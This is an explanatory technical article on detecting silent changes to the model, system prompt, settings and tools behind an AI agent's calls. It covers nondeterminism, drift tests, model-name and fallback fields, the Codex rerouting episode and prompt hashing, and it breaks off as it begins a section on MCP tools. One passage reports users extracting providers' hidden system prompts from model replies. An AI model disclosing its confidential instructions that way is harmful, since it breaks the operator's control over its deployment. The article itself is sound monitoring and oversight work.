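# Verifying Which Model, System Prompt and Tools Served an AI Agent's Request

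## What makes up an agent call and what can change unannounced

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model produces text, and the program treats part of that text as an instruction to use a tool, such as a database lookup or a payment. The program then adds the tool's result to the model's input for the next round. The operator, who builds and runs the agent, usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which hosts it on its own servers.

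The agent's behaviour therefore depends on parts that belong to at least two organisations, and each can change its own parts at any time. A silent change is a change to the model, prompt, settings, tools or serving system that nobody announced to the operator or user it affects. Such changes are hard to detect because the operator cannot inspect the provider's servers, and a hosted model can answer the same request differently even when nothing has changed.

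### A refund request from end to end

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a support agent that handles refund disputes to explain why agents vary between runs. The agent has tools for looking up an order, issuing a refund or a credit, and escalating to a human. Suppose a customer writes to such an agent that order A173 arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The operator's code first assembles a request. It specifies the model with a string called the model ID. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, here the refund policy. Settings control things like the answer's length and randomness. Each tool is defined by a name, a description in plain English and a schema for its arguments. The request ends with the customer's message and whatever the code has retrieved about the account.

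The request may next pass through a gateway, a service that forwards traffic to many providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one gateway, OpenRouter, as a route to more than 60 providers and 500 models. Several providers may host the same openly published model, so the gateway's choice of provider also determines whose hardware and software run it.

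The request reaches the provider at an endpoint, which is the network address and model name through which the provider serves a model. A router picks a group of servers. Safety classifiers screen the traffic, and if one blocks the request, the provider may send it to a different model, which is called a fallback. The provider may also add its own instructions to the operator's. Serving software then groups the request with other customers' requests, runs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at some numerical precision, and picks the output piece by piece.

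The model returns a structured instruction to run the order lookup with the argument A173. It doesn't run any tools itself. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that the operator's code runs the lookup and sends a second request with the result. Only then can the model answer or return another instruction, such as one to issue the refund. Anthropic runs server tools, such as web search, on its own machines. A single refund therefore takes several calls, and different servers may handle them.

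| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see the change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider |
| Numerical precision | Provider | Provider |
| Serving software and hardware | Provider | Provider |
| Router | Provider; gateway | Whoever runs the router |
| Safety classifiers | Provider | Provider; the operator may see a refusal or a reported fallback |
| Provider-added instructions | Provider | Provider; the operator may see a different input token count |
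| Operator's system prompt | Operator; supplier of its agent framework | Operator, if it inspects the final request |
| Settings | Operator; framework supplier; provider, for defaults | Operator, for values it sets itself |
| Tool definitions | Operator; owner of a remote tool server | Operator, if it compares what it receives |
| Code behind the tools | Whoever runs the tool | Whoever runs the tool |

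### Changes that have happened

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises only fixed weights, which don't guarantee fixed behaviour. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September of that year. From 5 August, the router sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another fault, a misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave high probability to absurd output, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

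The third fault was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. The shortcut returned wrong results only at certain batch sizes and model configurations. An older workaround for a clash between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic had hidden the problem until Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August. Any of these faults could have affected a refund agent even if its operator had changed nothing.

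Instructions added by the provider are easier to overlook. Anthropic adds a system prompt whenever a request defines tools, and its documentation lists the length as 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. For the older Claude Opus 4.1 under the default tool setting, Anthropic listed 346 tokens in October 2025 and now lists 313. It may have changed the prompt or only corrected the documentation.

OpenAI's GPT-5 appears to receive a hidden prompt too. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked it for the current date through the API and got the right one. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, he got the same date in French. On OpenAI's developer forum, a poster in the thread *TO OPENAI* extracted hidden instructions from August 2025 that told the model to avoid heavy formatting unless asked. Instructions extracted later, in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt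 breaks evaluations*, instead allow markdown when it suits the audience. Users extracted these texts from the model's replies, so the exact wording is uncertain. But if the refund agent's code parses the model's replies, a change like this could break it.

The operator's own layers can also change, particularly when it builds on someone else's framework. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes affecting its coding product, its agent development kit and its Cowork product. The API was unaffected. One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, though Anthropic did explain that one in a dialog inside the product. A second had a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of a resumed session. The third added a line to the system prompt limiting answer length. Weeks of internal testing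 had found no harm from that line, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop.

Sometimes the user is the one who doesn't know about a change. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the Grok chatbot on X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

A tool's behavior can change while its definition stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a query for active records differs very little in its text from one for active and pending records. If a developer narrows the order lookup to active records only, the model still receives the same tool description, but the agent tells a customer with a pending order that it doesn't exist.

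### Three questions about one answer

It helps to keep apart three things that people tend to run together when they ask whether "the model" has changed.

A hash can establish what the operator sent. It is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and in practice any edit to the data changes it, even changing a 30-day refund window to 31 days. If two hashes match, the bytes are the same, but a mismatch doesn't show how much changed or whether the change matters. The hash also covers the request only as it was when the operator computed the hash. A gateway could rewrite the request afterwards, and the provider adds its own instructions later still.

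Fields in the response, such as the model name, are the provider's own report of what answered the request.

The served model is the one that produced the response, regardless of the model named in the request or the label. Identifying it requires either an analysis of the outputs or a technical proof tied to the computation.

Anthropic's routing fault shows that confirming the request and the model does not confirm how the model was served. Hashes of the refund agent's requests would have matched throughout, and the label "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been correct, since the misrouted requests still went to that model. The answers were worse because the fault was in how the provider served the model.

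### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For token *i* with score *z*ᵢ the probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probabilities spread out. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a refund agent with four possible next moves and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (They treat each move as a single token, which real systems mostly don't.)

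| Next move | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability at temperature 1. Here it is about −0.45 for looking up the order and −3.95 for denying the request. Some providers return logprobs along with the text. These are useful for detecting changes because they show small shifts in probability that don't change the chosen token.

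Sampling is the obvious source of variation. At temperature 1 the software draws from these probabilities, so about one run in five escalates the case, while most look up the order. Each new token is added to the input for the next step, so runs that drew different tokens continue from different inputs.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Horace He investigates why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of additions can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. He shows that the usual explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models, because repeating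 the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits.

He identifies batch size as the cause. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and when a batch is large, each processor core can do one complete sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several of them and adds up the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic slightly alters the scores for the refund request.

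Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on an openly published Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

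That repair slows generation. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, on code that Thinking Machines had not much optimised. Other serving software has since added the option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. But an operator who rents a model can't turn this mode on on the provider's servers.

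Hardware also adds variation. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for equivalent quality on all of them, which is a looser standard than identical arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found slightly more variation on one type of Nvidia GPU than on another, and signs that using more GPUs increases it. Running the calculation in 32-bit precision removed most of the variation. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is large for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. In the refund example at temperature 1, the lookup and the escalation therefore fall in the unstable range, while the denial is almost unaffected.

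### Telling a change from noise

A single differing answer proves very little, so the statistical checks compare collections of answers. A two-sample test takes two sets of outputs, for example 100 logprobs recorded last week and 100 recorded today for the same prompt, and checks whether one unchanged source could plausibly have produced both. In the permutation version, the tester measures the gap between the two sets, then pools all 200 values and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, measuring the gap each time. The p-value is the fraction of random splits that give a gap at least as large as the real one. If that fraction is only 1 in 100, chance is a poor explanation for the real gap.

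The tester must choose the p-value below which to raise an alarm. This threshold sets the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. At a rate of 1%, a monitor that runs one test every hour would raise about 88 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold or a method that accumulates evidence over time.

Power is the probability that the test detects a change that has occurred. It rises with the number of samples and the size of the change, so a figure for power means little without the change it refers to. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) swapped models, serving software and precision on their own endpoint, and their monitor detected each swap at the next check. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the monitor needed 18 checks to detect the change.

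To compare methods without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the ROC AUC. Chauvin and colleagues, for instance, compare a model with itself many times, then with an altered copy many times. The AUC is the probability that a random comparison with the altered copy gives a larger gap than a random comparison of the model with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A method with a high AUC can still have poor power at the very low false-alarm rate that an hourly monitor needs, so the AUC is more useful for ranking methods than for predicting how well one will work in service.

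### One call or a whole period

The operator can file a hash or a response field next to the refund that the call led to, whereas a statistical test describes an endpoint over a period. Leshin and colleagues send 800 short requests for each fingerprint of an endpoint, typically every few hours. When their monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. An operator can use such an alarm to date a change to some interval between checks, but not to identify which server handled order A173.

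A monitor that detects no change also doesn't show that any particular call was served correctly. If a monitor had sent 800 test requests while Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of traffic, about six would have reached the wrong servers, too few for most tests to detect. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that started on a wrong server tended to stay there. An agent could have handled every step of a customer's refund badly on a day when tests of the endpoint as a whole looked normal.

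## What the provider's response says about the model that answered

The large providers return a model name with every answer, in a field next to the text. Reading that field is the easiest check an operator has, and it covers each call separately, including the one that refunded order A173. Knowing which name to expect is harder, because one model can have several names and a different model from the one requested can properly answer a request.

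### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights. An alias is a model name that the provider may point to a newer snapshot. An operator that requests an alias gets both the provider's improvements and its mistakes without editing any code.

Anthropic uses both. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, a full model ID ended in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, though Anthropic says it is a common misconception that such IDs are aliases. Anthropic has committed not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and to release any new version under a new ID. An operator therefore has to know a model's generation to tell whether an undated ID is an alias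 or a snapshot.

The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable ID starts behaving oddly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

OpenAI also has dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that, for its specialised cybersecurity models, the model an alias resolves to can change and depends on the access that OpenAI has approved. Two projects could therefore send the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

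Cloud platforms also write model IDs in their own ways, and these differences don't mean that the model has changed. The Sonnet 4.5 snapshot is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon Bedrock, while Google Cloud puts an @ sign before the date. For some newer models, Bedrock also requires a prefix such as `global.` or `us.`, which specifies how Amazon may route the request between regions.

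### The check itself

The check compares the served name with a list that somebody approved in advance. That list belongs in the manifest, the approved record of model ID, settings and hashes for one release of an agent. The procedure is short:

1. Before release, write the exact snapshot into the manifest, along with any fallback models the agent may use. If the code sends an alias, look up its current snapshot and write that down too.
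2. On every call, log the model ID that the code requested, the model name in the response, and the response's own ID.
3. Convert the names to one spelling, so that platform prefixes and suffixes don't cause false alarms.
4. Compare the served name with the manifest, and flag anything that isn't on it.

Anthropic's Models API can do the lookup in the first step. According to Anthropic's *Get a Model*, a request with an alias returns the model ID behind it. The same response has a field for the fallback models that Anthropic permits for that model.

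Suppose the refund agent requests `claude-sonnet-4-5` and Anthropic points that alias to a newer snapshot. If the operator's code looks up the alias again for each comparison, it will get the newer snapshot's name, which matches the response, and the check will miss the change it was built to find. Comparing the response with the snapshot name in the manifest reveals the change at the first call after the switch.

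| Name in the response | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The approved snapshot | The provider reports the expected model | Log it |
| The alias, unchanged | The provider hasn't revealed the snapshot | Log it as unresolved |
| An approved fallback | The first model declined this request or an earlier one | Log it with the reason |
| Another snapshot of the same model | The alias has moved | Flag it |
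| A different model | Rerouting, substitution by a gateway, or the operator's own configuration error | Flag it |
| No name at all | The provider or gateway omitted the field | Log it as unknown, never as a match |

The comparison needs no test prompts or extra calls to the model. It has no false-alarm rate or power in the statistical sense, because the check is exact if the provider fills in the field correctly and worthless if not.

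### Anthropic's fallback record

Anthropic has the most detailed public format for reporting that a second model answered. Several of its recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, run with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as an ordinary successful response whose `stop_reason` is "refusal", along with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Harmless requests can trigger the classifiers, so a customer who writes to the refund agent about a hacked account might conceivably set off the cyber classifier.

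The operator can ask Anthropic to retry such requests on another model by adding a `fallbacks` parameter, a feature still in beta. If the operator sets it to "default", Anthropic picks the model according to the refusal category. Anthropic doesn't publish that routing for each model, and its recommendations can change. The operator can instead name up to three models, which makes the manifest easy to write. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the retry. If the requested model is overloaded, the operator gets an error.

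Anthropic's own example has Claude Fable 5 declining a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answering it. The response records the handoff in three places.

| Field | Contents in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `model`, at the top level | `claude-opus-4-8` | Names the model that produced the returned message |
| `fallback` block in the content | From `claude-fable-5`, to `claude-opus-4-8`, trigger "refusal", category "cyber" | Marks the point of the handoff and gives the reason |
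| `usage.iterations` | A `message` entry for Fable 5 with 535 input and 0 output tokens; a `fallback_message` entry for Opus 4.8 with 412 input and 264 output tokens | Lists every attempt |

In the fallback block, the "to" name is always the resolved ID of the model that takes over. When the requested model was the one that declined, the "from" name repeats the string the operator sent, which may be an alias. A program that compares the two names without first resolving the "from" name can give a wrong result.

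The top-level token counts cover only the attempt that produced the answer. The list in `usage.iterations` also records what Anthropic bills for in each attempt, at that model's rates, so an operator can compare it with the invoice. The comparison is a useful consistency check, although both records come from Anthropic.

A fallback can change the settings as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a thinking mode that lets it reason between tool calls. When a request with that mode falls back to Claude Sonnet 5 under the current version of the feature, Anthropic runs the second attempt with thinking disabled. An operator that names its own fallbacks can also give each one a different output limit or thinking setting. So the log needs to include the settings used for the model that answered, which may differ from the agent's usual ones.

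### Where a simple comparison goes wrong

Many agents stream their answers, so the provider sends the text in pieces as the model generates it. Anthropic's stream opens with an event called `message_start`, which contains a model name. If the first model declines before producing any output, Anthropic holds the event back until the fallback attempt starts, and the name is correct. But a classifier can stop the model partway through its answer, after `message_start` has named the requested model. Anthropic doesn't withdraw that event, and the fallback model continues from the partial text. A logger that reads only the opening event then records "Claude Fable 5" for an answer that Claude Opus 4.8 finished.

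The logger has to read the stream to the end to record the right model. The "to" name in the fallback block and the `fallback_message` entry in the final usage data both identify the fallback model. When the same refusal happens without streaming, Anthropic leaves out the partial answer, and the fallback model starts again without seeing it.

If the model changes mid-stream, an agent that moves money could repeat a payment as well as record the wrong model. Anthropic passes only the text of the partial answer to the second model. Suppose Fable 5 produced an instruction to refund order A173 before the classifier stopped it, and the operator's code runs each instruction as soon as it is complete. Opus 4.8 would then continue without a record of the refund instruction and could issue it again. Anthropic tells operators to drop such tool instructions from the conversation on the next turn, but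 that doesn't undo a payment. It is safer to wait for the end of the stream before running anything that can't be reversed.

Later turns in the same conversation cause a different error. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model answered and sends later requests that include `fallbacks` straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. No model declines on those later turns, so the responses contain no fallback block. If the first of six turns in the refund conversation falls back, a log that counts fallback blocks could show one fallback even though Opus 4.8 answered all six. The later turns can be identified by the top-level model name and a `fallback_message` entry with no entry for the requested model beside it. Sticky routing is best-effort, so Anthropic may try the requested model again at any time, and the conversation can switch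 back.

A `fallback_message` entry also doesn't prove that the fallback model answered. If every model in the chain declines, the last one still appears under that label, and the response is its refusal. Anthropic's sample code therefore checks for both a `fallback_message` entry and a stop reason other than "refusal".

Operators can also run the retry on their own side. Anthropic's software kit includes a component that catches a refusal, sends the request again to another model and stays with that model for the rest of the conversation. A logger below this component, at the network connection, would record a match because both the retried request and the answer would name Opus 4.8. It is therefore better to take the expected name from the manifest than from the outgoing request.

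Refusals are easy to overlook because they return HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a dashboard that counts server errors never shows them. Anthropic recommends logging one event for every refusal and another for every answer from a fallback model, then raising an alert on the gap between the two counts. It also warns that the `fallbacks` parameter doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool. If the refund agent's order lookup uses a separate model to read old emails, that call needs its own `fallbacks` setting and log entry.

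### Backend fingerprints

A model name can stay the same while the serving system changes. To help detect such changes, OpenAI introduced the `system_fingerprint` field in November 2023. It contains a short string that represents the configuration of the servers behind the model. OpenAI also introduced `seed`, a request parameter it uses to make random sampling repeatable as far as it can. An operator can send the same request with the same seed on two days and compare the fingerprints if the answers differ. Different fingerprints suggest that OpenAI changed something on its side.

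The fingerprint begins with "fp_" and continues with characters that only OpenAI can interpret, so the operator can't tell new weights from a new graphics driver, or an important change from a trivial one. If a provider runs two configurations side by side, the fingerprint can alternate from call to call even though neither has changed. Microsoft warns users of its Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models, that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. Changes in batch size could explain this, since they don't change the configuration.

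The `system_fingerprint` field has also become less useful. OpenAI has marked `seed` as deprecated, meaning that it discourages new use and may remove the parameter. The fingerprint belongs to OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, and even there it can be empty. The newer Responses interface, which Codex uses, has neither field. xAI's chat interface, which resembles OpenAI's older one, also returns a fingerprint, but Anthropic has no equivalent.

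| Service | Field for the served model | Field for the serving system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `model`, plus the fallback record | None |
| OpenAI | `model` | `system_fingerprint`, in Chat Completions only |
| Azure OpenAI | `model` | `system_fingerprint`, in Chat Completions only |
| xAI | `model` | `system_fingerprint`, in chat completions |
| Google Gemini API | `modelVersion` | None |
| OpenRouter | `model` | Name of the hosting provider; `system_fingerprint` if the host supplies one |

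Google's `modelVersion` field serves the same purpose as the model name in other providers' responses. OpenRouter also records which company served a call, and the operator can look this up by the call's ID after it finishes. For an open model, the host can matter more than the model name. But OpenRouter can only pass on what the host reports about its own servers.

An operator that receives fingerprints can log them for free and run a statistical test when a new one appears. A new fingerprint alone is not enough reason to roll back an agent.

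### GPT-5.2 in the Codex logs

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discovered an unannounced model substitution in February 2026 by reading the model field. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) records the release of a new Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February. A week later, a paying subscriber complained in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that Codex was silently sending requests to the older GPT-5.2. The subscriber had been using Codex since the morning and switched on detailed logging after it became much slower in the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The log contained a completed response from 20:41 UTC on 12 February whose model field read `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`.

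OpenAI says this was a safety measure. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that legitimate work might sometimes trigger the classifiers. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

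The same page may also explain why the change affected a whole afternoon's work. OpenAI said its checks at the time mostly applied to whole accounts, and that it planned to move to checking individual requests. So one suspicious-looking session could plausibly send unrelated coding work from the same account to the older model as well.

Users thought the classifiers were flagging the wrong people. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one poster accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity". A commenter under the Hacker News post reported that the rerouting came back even after they had verified their identity. In another Hacker News discussion, which usefulposter started, a commenter blamed a bug that had flagged innocent users and said OpenAI had since fixed it. That may be right, but the commenter gave no source, and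 OpenAI's explanation of the rerouting doesn't mention a bug.

The scale is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote that it expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected, which is a forecast, not a count. Even if the forecast is right, a large share of one customer's traffic could be affected, particularly if that customer works in security.

To remedy this, OpenAI made the Codex program perform the check described above. Matin (2026) made the change in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* on 16 February, four days after the subscriber's log entry. The program now read the served model from a response header or from the response itself, compared it with the requested model, and showed one warning per turn if they differed. It also covered model changes in the middle of a stream. In version 0.102.0 of Codex, OpenAI then added a notification called `model/rerouted`, listed among the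 new features, so that other programs built on Codex could display the event. The notification includes the old and new models, a reason, and identifiers for the conversation and the turn.

Its only permitted reason at first was high-risk cyber activity. But the description of the code change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, explains that the format is deliberately generic to allow for future uses "including capacity planning". The developers foresaw that OpenAI might one day reroute requests because its servers were full, so an operator shouldn't assume that only suspicious requests get a different model.

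OpenAI treated its API differently from Codex. If it detects too much suspicious activity from an API customer, it may suspend that customer's access to the model, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. An error is harder to miss than a switch to another model, but it stops the agent, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to wait, try another model or pass its own customer to a human.

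By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its practice for the newer GPT-5.6 models. It runs an additional check on suspicious requests. The check can take longer, and the user may choose to retry the request on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". This promise covers only the retry button, so it doesn't rule out rerouting by other means.

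### An unsigned statement

OpenAI changed the model without an on-screen notice, but the Codex subscriber could find the substitution because the model field was accurate. No technical constraint forces a provider to keep that field accurate, and a provider can change its disclosure policy in a day.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. Researchers objected loudly. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company changed the policy in June 2026, the day after the release. It announced that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The published accounts do not specify what the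 API's model field contained for those requests before the reversal. Anthropic's current documentation covers this kind of request under the refusal category "frontier_llm".

The model name in a response is text that some program inserts. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, lets the host choose that name. A host could load a smaller model, or the right model at reduced precision, and label it as the original. A mistake in a configuration file could also produce a wrong label, and a gateway between the operator and the provider could rewrite the name.

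None of these fields contains a signature over the answer. The encrypted connection lets the operator confirm that the response came from the server at the other end, whether the provider's or a gateway's, but the operator cannot later prove to an auditor what that server sent. Signed and hardware-attested responses address this, but they cost more and are so far available for fewer models.

A mismatch between these fields and the request is nonetheless good evidence that a different model answered, because a provider has little reason to claim falsely that it served an older or weaker model than the customer paid for. The operator can usually trust the mismatch and act on it immediately. A match is much weaker evidence that the requested model answered, because a provider that had quietly substituted a cheaper one would return the same name as an honest provider.

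## Hashing the system prompt, settings and tool definitions

The model name in a response is only as reliable as the provider that writes it. An operator can check its own part of the request without trusting anyone else, by hashing what it sends and comparing the result with the hash of the version it approved. Hashing a few kilobytes takes microseconds on an ordinary server and needs no extra calls to the model. Deciding what to hash is harder, because a request mixes text that should change regularly, such as the date, with text that should change only with approval, such as a refund limit.

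### The procedure

An operator can hash at two moments. A release-time check hashes the files before the agent goes live, and a run-time check hashes each request as it leaves. The run-time version goes like this:

1. Capture the request at the last point the operator controls, just before it goes to the provider or gateway. An agent framework can add text after the operator's own code has finished, so hashing the prompt file alone isn't enough.
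2. Separate the fixed template from the variables, such as the date and the customer's name.
3. Write each part in canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing data as bytes, so that equal content gives equal hashes.
4. Hash each part with SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit value.
5. Put the part hashes in a fixed order and hash that list.
6. Compare the results with the manifest.
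7. Allow the request, allow it with a warning, or block it.

The second step is awkward because the captured request contains the finished prompt, with the date and name already filled in. The operator's code can solve this by filling in the approved template with the same values and checking that the result is identical to the captured text. If a framework has appended a sentence, the two texts will differ.

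The variables need their own rules, since any text can enter through a variable without changing the template's hash. The code might require the date to be today's and the name to be shorter than 100 characters. If a developer turns the refund limit into a variable, the template's hash no longer covers the limit, so a rule has to cover it instead.

For the refund agent, the manifest could look like this:

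| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | The approved snapshot and any permitted fallback models |
| H1 | Hash of the system prompt template |
| H2 | Hash of the settings |
| H3 | Hash of the order lookup's definition |
| H4 | Hash of the refund tool's definition |
| H5 | Hash of the credit tool's definition |
| H6 | Hash of the escalation tool's definition |
| H7 | Hash of the ordered list H1 to H6 |
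| Variables | Permitted names, formats and lengths |
| Approval | Who approved the release, and when |

The operator should store the approved text along with the hashes. A hash can show that the refund policy changed, but the reviewer needs both texts to see how it changed.

The settings hash covers only the settings that the operator sends. If the code leaves out the temperature or reasoning effort, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change that default without changing the hash. It is safer to send every setting that matters, even when its value matches the default.

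The customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls have no approved version, so they don't belong in the manifest. The operator can still hash them for its logs.

### Canonical form

Agents send settings and tool definitions as JSON, a text format made of named values. Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or with the names in a different order, and ordinary hashes of the two versions would differ. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, solves this by defining a canonical form. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a specification for signing tool definitions, lists the main rules: sorting the names, removing the whitespace between items, writing numbers in one standard way and leaving the text inside strings unchanged.

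Under these rules, temperatures of 0.70 and 0.7 give the same hash. An accented letter can still cause a mismatch, because Unicode allows "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the standard doesn't merge the two. The standard also preserves the order of lists, so if the tools arrive in a different order, the operator should sort them by name before hashing and sending them.

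The system prompt is plain text, so the JSON rules don't apply to it. The operator only has to choose one character encoding and one line-ending format, since line endings differ between Windows and Linux.

Two requests with the same canonical hash could still give the model slightly different input, because a provider may keep the order of names it received when it turns each tool definition into tokens. An operator can avoid this by sending the canonical form itself, so that it hashes the same bytes it sends.

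### Three changes to the refund agent

Suppose the operator's template contains the sentence "Refund up to $50 without asking a human." Over one week, a library update reorders the names in the refund tool's schema, the date changes, and then someone changes the limit in that sentence to $500.

| Change | H1, template | H2, settings | H3 to H6, tools | H7, whole list | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
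| Reordered names in the refund tool's schema | Same | Same | Same | Same | Allow |
| New date | Same | Same | Same | Same | Allow, and log the date |
| Limit raised from $50 to $500 | Different | Same | Same | Different | Block |

If the operator had not used a canonical form before hashing, the library update would have changed H4 and raised a false alarm. If the operator had hashed the finished prompt, which includes the date, H1 would have changed every midnight and staff would soon have ignored the alarms.

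H7 is enough to tell whether the whole request matches, and the other hashes show which part changed. If only H1 and H7 have changed, the engineer on call knows to look at the system prompt. Operators with long prompts can also hash each section, so that an edit to the refund policy shows up separately from an edit to the greeting.

How strict the response should be depends on which part changed. A change to the definition of a tool that pays out money justifies blocking the request, while a reworded description of a read-only lookup might only need a warning.

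### Secret prompts

Operators often treat their system prompts as confidential but share the hashes with auditors or store them in logs that many staff can read. A plain hash can reveal a short prompt, because SHA-256 is a public algorithm and anyone who has the hash can guess a text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

The guesser may already know part of the text. Suppose a former employee remembers the refund template but not the current limit. A program can hash the template with every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $10,000 in well under a second, and one of the results will match H1. Hashing each section separately makes guessing even easier because each section is shorter than the whole.

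A keyed hash prevents this. The usual method, HMAC, combines the data with a secret key, and nobody can test guesses without that key. Equal prompts still give equal hashes under the same key, so the comparison with the manifest works as before. But an auditor needs the key as well as the text to verify a prompt, and the operator must record which key it used, because a new key changes every hash.

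### Prompts stored with the provider

Some providers let an operator store a prompt on their servers and refer to it by an ID and a version number. The request then contains this reference instead of the prompt's text, so a hash of the request would stay the same if the text stored under that reference changed.

The operator therefore has to specify the version in every request. Otherwise, the provider may use whichever version is current, and the reference then works like a model alias. The operator can also download the stored text before release, put its hash in the manifest, and repeat the download periodically. This confirms what the provider returned on each download, but for any particular call the operator still relies on the provider's promise that a numbered version never changes.

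### Instructions that the provider adds

The method's main limit is that a hash covers only the bytes the operator sent, so it can't show which instructions the provider added afterwards. If Anthropic rewrote the system prompt that it adds to requests with tools, H1 to H7 would all still match.

The input token count in the response is a partial check. If the same bytes count as 30 more tokens than they did yesterday, the provider has probably added something or changed how it splits text into tokens. The count wouldn't reveal a rewrite with the same number of tokens. Vincent Schmalbach's *What Is a System Fingerprint in LLM APIs?* points out that the `system_fingerprint` field doesn't cover the prompt, so it wouldn't reveal the rewrite either. The remaining evidence is the model's answers, from which a tester can sometimes infer a hidden instruction.

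### Tools from someone else's server

The refund agent's operator wrote its own tool definitions, so they change only when the operator edits them. Many agents instead get tools from other organisations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Suppose the operator replaces its order lookup with one from a delivery company, which runs an MCP server. The agent contains an MCP client that connects to that server.

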